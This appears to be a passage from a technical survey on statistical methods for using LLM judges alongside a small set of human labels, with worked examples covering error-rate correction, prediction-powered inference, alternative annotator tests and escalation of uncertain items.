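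Researchers can keep the variation in human ratings by comparing distributions instead of single labels. Elangovan and colleagues group items by their median human rating, then compare all the human ratings in each group with all the judge's ratings. For coherence on SummEval, this showed that Mistral Large never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. This pattern was not visible in the judge's correlation of 0.56 with the experts. Pooling ratings can hide a rare but serious error on one item, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend also reporting agreement on the items where people were unanimous.

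He and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps individual ratings but gives less weight to contested items. An item's weight is the average distance between a random rating and people's ratings, minus the average distance between two people's ratings, with a minimum of zero. If three people rate an item 1, 3 and 5, their ratings are 2.67 points apart on average, while a random rating on an evenly used five-point scale would be only 1.73 points from theirs, so the item gets zero weight. If all three give a 5, the weight is 2. This weighting makes sense for finding a judge's clear mistakes, but it leaves out the cases on which users differ most.

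He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for those cases. To identify them, a developer needs several human labels per item. Chatbot Arena's votes don't provide these, because almost every comparison has its own prompt and a single voter.

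## Combining automatic verdicts with a small set of human labels

Most teams can afford a few hundred human labels, and a judge model can add thousands of verdicts for a few dollars. If people label a sample of the items the judge model has judged, comparing the two sets of verdicts shows how the judge errs. A developer can use this comparison to correct the judge's average verdict, to decide whether the judge can replace a human annotator, or to choose which items people should check. All these methods assume the human labels are correct, so at best they recover the verdicts the same people would have given.

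### Correcting for known error rates

A judge's sensitivity is the share of a model's real wins, as people see them, that it marks as wins. Its specificity is the share of real losses that it marks as losses. If the true win rate is w, then

observed win rate = sensitivity × w + (1 − specificity) × (1 − w)

The first term counts the wins that the judge recognizes, and the second counts the losses it mistakes for wins. Collecting the terms in w gives

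observed win rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × w + (1 − specificity)

and solving for w gives

w = (observed win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 reports a win rate of 55%, the corrected win rate is (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.50, or 50%. Out of 100 comparisons, the judge recognized 40 of the 50 wins and counted 15 of the 50 losses as wins. The size and direction of its error depend on the true win rate. The same judge would report 40% for a model with a true win rate of 20%, 60% for a model at 60%, and 70% for a model at 80%.

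Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models, together with a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The squared standard error is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + w² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − w)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

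where p is the observed win rate, n the number of automatic verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of human-labelled wins and losses. More automatic verdicts reduce only the first term. With 4,000 verdicts, the 50% in the example would have a margin of error of about 3 points if the error rates were known exactly. If they come from 100 labelled wins and 100 labelled losses, the margin is about 12 points.

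In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than ten points. But the observed rate there is 30% and the specificity 0.70, so the corrected rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. With the same judge and an observed rate of 60%, the corrected rate would be 50% and the interval about 18 points wide. In their test on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, the correction removed most of the bias and the 95% intervals were reliable, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

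A release decision may need only a yes or no. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass threshold instead of correcting the score. Suppose a developer accepts at most 5% harmful answers, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. The judge would flag 0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 14% of answers from a model exactly at the limit, so the developer tests whether the share flagged is below 14%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate itself, jointly with the judge's two error rates, from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one.

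### When the error rates differ between models

The correction still works if the share of good answers differs between the labelled items and the items under test, because it uses separate error rates for wins and losses. Error rates measured once can be safely reused for a new model only if the judge errs at the same rates on that model's answers.

Suppose models A and B both have a true win rate of 50%, but B's bad answers are more polished, so the judge's specificity is 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. With a sensitivity of 0.80 for both, the judge's verdicts give win rates of 55% for A and 60% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 50% and 60%. The correction doubles B's false lead from five points to ten because it divides the difference by 0.50, which is A's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

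Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key that shows which answers are correct. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with error rates shared by both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference near zero, but the interval ranged from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

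The problem was clearly visible in the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is known as Youden's J. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, and it was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between the models, and confidence intervals for both. On maths questions these figures looked acceptable, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied. Checking J for each model also requires labels on each model's answers, so sharing the correction saves much less labelling than the developer hoped.

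### Prediction-powered inference

A different method corrects the average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference computes

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled items

Suppose a judge gives a model a win rate of 55% over 4,000 instructions. On 200 randomly chosen instructions that people have also labelled, the judge's figure is 57% and the human figure is 51%. The corrected estimate is 55 + (51 − 57) = 49%.

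The method is unbiased because the labelled items are a random sample. On average over such samples, the gap between human and judge scores is the same as in the whole set, so adding it to the judge's average gives the human average. This holds whatever causes the gap, including a preference for long answers or for the judge's own style. If people label only the hard or interesting items, however, the gap in the sample may differ from the overall gap, which would bias the estimate.

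Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with error-rate correction. They also cover a version called PPI++, which gives the judge a weight:

estimate = human average on the labelled items + weight × (judge's average on the other items − judge's average on the labelled items)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. PPI++ uses the weight that minimizes the variance. The table applies the variance formulas to the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70, assuming 200 human labels, 4,000 further automatic verdicts and a true win rate of 50%.

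| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 55% | ±1.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 50% | ±12.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ±6.0 points |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centered on the wrong value. Error-rate correction does worse than the human labels alone because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence they provide about the model. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference is always more precise than error-rate correction when the judge is better than chance but imperfect.

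Even PPI++ saves few human labels when the judge is weak. If automatic verdicts are plentiful, the share of human labels it saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, the 4,000 automatic verdicts are worth about 63 extra human labels. They would be worth about 310 if the judge were right 90% of the time on both wins and losses, and about 19 if it were right 65% of the time on both. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) propose in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* rerunning the judge on the items where its scores vary most. This reduces random noise in the scores but not the judge's consistent errors.

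Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair as the labelled set. The 90% intervals from error-rate correction were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless. Those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. But the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give a width of about 0.25 by the usual formula, so the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, don't seem to have reduced the need for human labels in this test.

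In the biology comparison, PPI++ identified the right winner but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. An unbiased method can still be wrong when the labelled sample is unlucky. PPI++ also needs new labels for every new model. Fiedler shows that reusing another model's labels, with the weight chosen to remove bias, turns PPI++ into error-rate correction, which carries the same risk of a false winner. Lee and colleagues prefer error-rate correction because a labelled set collected earlier often has a different share of good answers, which biases prediction-powered inference. A developer who can label a random sample of the new model's answers avoids that problem and has little reason to accept the wider interval of error-rate correction.

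### When a judge saves human labels

People could instead spend all their time labelling the model's answers directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when error-rate correction beats this, assuming unlimited automatic verdicts. If the true win rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, it must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval's data, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

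*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for eight models judging one another's answers. Error-rate correction needed fewer labels than direct labelling in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. These counts favour the judge because they assume the best possible split between correct and incorrect answers in the labelled set. In practice, people can't know which answers are correct before they label them.

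An accurate judge didn't always save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct labelling. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be 80.5% accurate and have a J of zero. GPT-5.5 was 89% accurate when judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and gave the largest saving, with direct labelling needing 1.45 times as many labels. A judge therefore helps least with the models that developers most want to test, those that are as good as the judge or better. These results would be less extreme with PPI++, which can fall back on the human labels when the judge is poor.

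### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model may replace a human annotator, for researchers who want to justify using a judge's labels as they are. At least three people and the judge model label the same 50 to 100 items. Each person is then left out in turn, and the test measures, for each item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people. It compares the percentage of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person with the percentage on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both percentages.

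Because a judge model is cheaper than a human annotator, it may do slightly worse and still win. The allowance is 10 percentage points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts. Suppose that on 100 items, the judge agrees better with the other annotators on 15, the left-out expert agrees better on 20, and the two tie on 65. The judge then does at least as well as the expert on 80% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. This five-point deficit is significantly smaller than 20 points, so the judge wins against this expert. The same results would not be enough against a crowd worker, because the deficit is not significantly smaller than 10 points. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people after adjusting for the number of tests.

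Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Almost all passed on restaurant reviews, but with a plain prompt none passed on MT-Bench's expert votes or SummEval's expert ratings. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval.

The test requires the same few people to label many items, which rules out data such as Chatbot Arena's votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from some of the same researchers, accepts labels from anyone but needs at least three per item, so Arena's single votes still don't qualify. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) changes. The judge passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement rises by less than 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement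 must stay above 0.56.

Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. On SummEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.65. On the one dataset with independent correct answers, which consisted of image labels, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a correct answer.

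Whether a judge passes depends on who is on the human panel, and SummEval's two panels show how much that choice can matter. A pass means little if the panel members hardly agree with one another. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, even a judge that labelled at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by following the majority while consistently contradicting a minority, and neither test can detect a bias that people and the judge share.

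Passing these tests also doesn't show that the judge can replace the whole panel, because both tests compare it with one person at a time. A judge can beat one person just by being more consistent, as AlpacaEval's evaluator did. Such a judge's remaining errors can still distort a ranking.

### Passing uncertain items to people

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a chain of judge models in which a cheap judge decides the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. The method estimates confidence by having the judge model imitate several annotators and measuring how much the imitated annotators agree. The user sets a target for agreement with people, and the method uses human-labelled items to find a confidence threshold above which the verdicts meet that target with high probability. Items that no judge is confident about can go to people.

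The number of labels affects which thresholds qualify. Suppose the target is 80% agreement and, above a certain threshold, the judge agrees with people on 166 of 200 labelled items, or 83%. The threshold fails because the true rate could plausibly be below 79%. At a stricter threshold with 176 agreements out of 200, the lower limit is about 84%, so the threshold qualifies. Trying many thresholds requires a further adjustment. The guarantee applies to the average over accepted items, not to any single verdict. It also holds only for items like the labelled ones, so it might not hold for a new model that writes in a different style.

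*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) ranks the verdicts of a panel of judge models by risk without human labels. Its score combines how undecided the panel is, how poorly each judge's confidence fits what the other judges' verdicts predict, and how much the verdicts shift when the answer order or grading instructions change. Each signal becomes a percentile, and the formula gives extra weight to a single high one. For example, percentiles of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 combine to 0.71, while their average is 0.63.

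On Chatbot Arena votes, the majority verdict of 17 judges was wrong on 34.3% of items overall but only 19.5% of the lower-risk half, which implies an error rate of about 49% on the higher-risk half, about the same as chance. On LLMBar, it was wrong on 37.1% of items overall and 23.8% of the lower-risk half, which implies about 50% on the higher-risk half. Having people judge the higher-risk half would help greatly on LLMBar, where experts nearly always agree. It would help less on Arena, because many of those items are probably close calls on which a second person would also disagree with the recorded vote.

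The risk score comes with no guarantee, so a user needs human labels to find out how often its "low risk" verdicts are wrong on new data. Simpler measures did nearly as well. On Arena, 22.2% of verdicts in the safer half were still wrong under the best of them. Cases where judges confidently agree for the same bad reason remain hard to catch, though Ba and colleagues report that their score finds more of them than competing measures do.

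Labels from escalated items can't serve as the random sample for prediction-powered inference, because they come only from the uncertain items. Choi and colleagues use confidence without this bias. They group a model's answers by its stated confidence, label a random sample from every group, and weight each group's result by its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points when larger groups received more labels, and 4.6 points when every group received the same number. A plain random sample would give about 2.8 points, so the gain is small. The method works even if the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as it is related to whether the answers are right.

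### A new model's Arena rating

Human votes on other models can also help rank a new one. In JudgeArena, the new model answers 1,000 prompts from a public release of Arena votes, and a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, compares each answer with the stored answer of a model that people have already voted on. A Bradley-Terry fit then combines these comparisons with the existing human votes. The human votes determine the strengths of the older models, and the comparisons place the new model among them. The developer doesn't have to rely on one baseline model or collect new votes.

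Lushtaku and colleagues measured JudgeArena's average error of 54 points by replacing all the human votes among 20 models with the judge's verdicts. When they estimated ratings for eight open models, they instead kept the human votes and added 1,000 comparisons decided by the judge for each model. Human votes on the opponents should make those estimates more accurate, but most of the eight were small models, weaker than the 20 in the test, and the judge may make different errors on their answers.

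Olmo 3 7B received 854 points and its reasoning version 886. The gap of 32 points is smaller than the average error of 54, so it is weak evidence of which model voters would prefer. The published intervals, from 807 to 881 and from 845 to 912, don't resolve this because they reflect only which comparisons were sampled and leave out any bias of the judge towards a model's style. The existing human votes can't correct that bias because none of them concern the new model's answers, but a few hundred new votes on those answers could, through prediction-powered inference.
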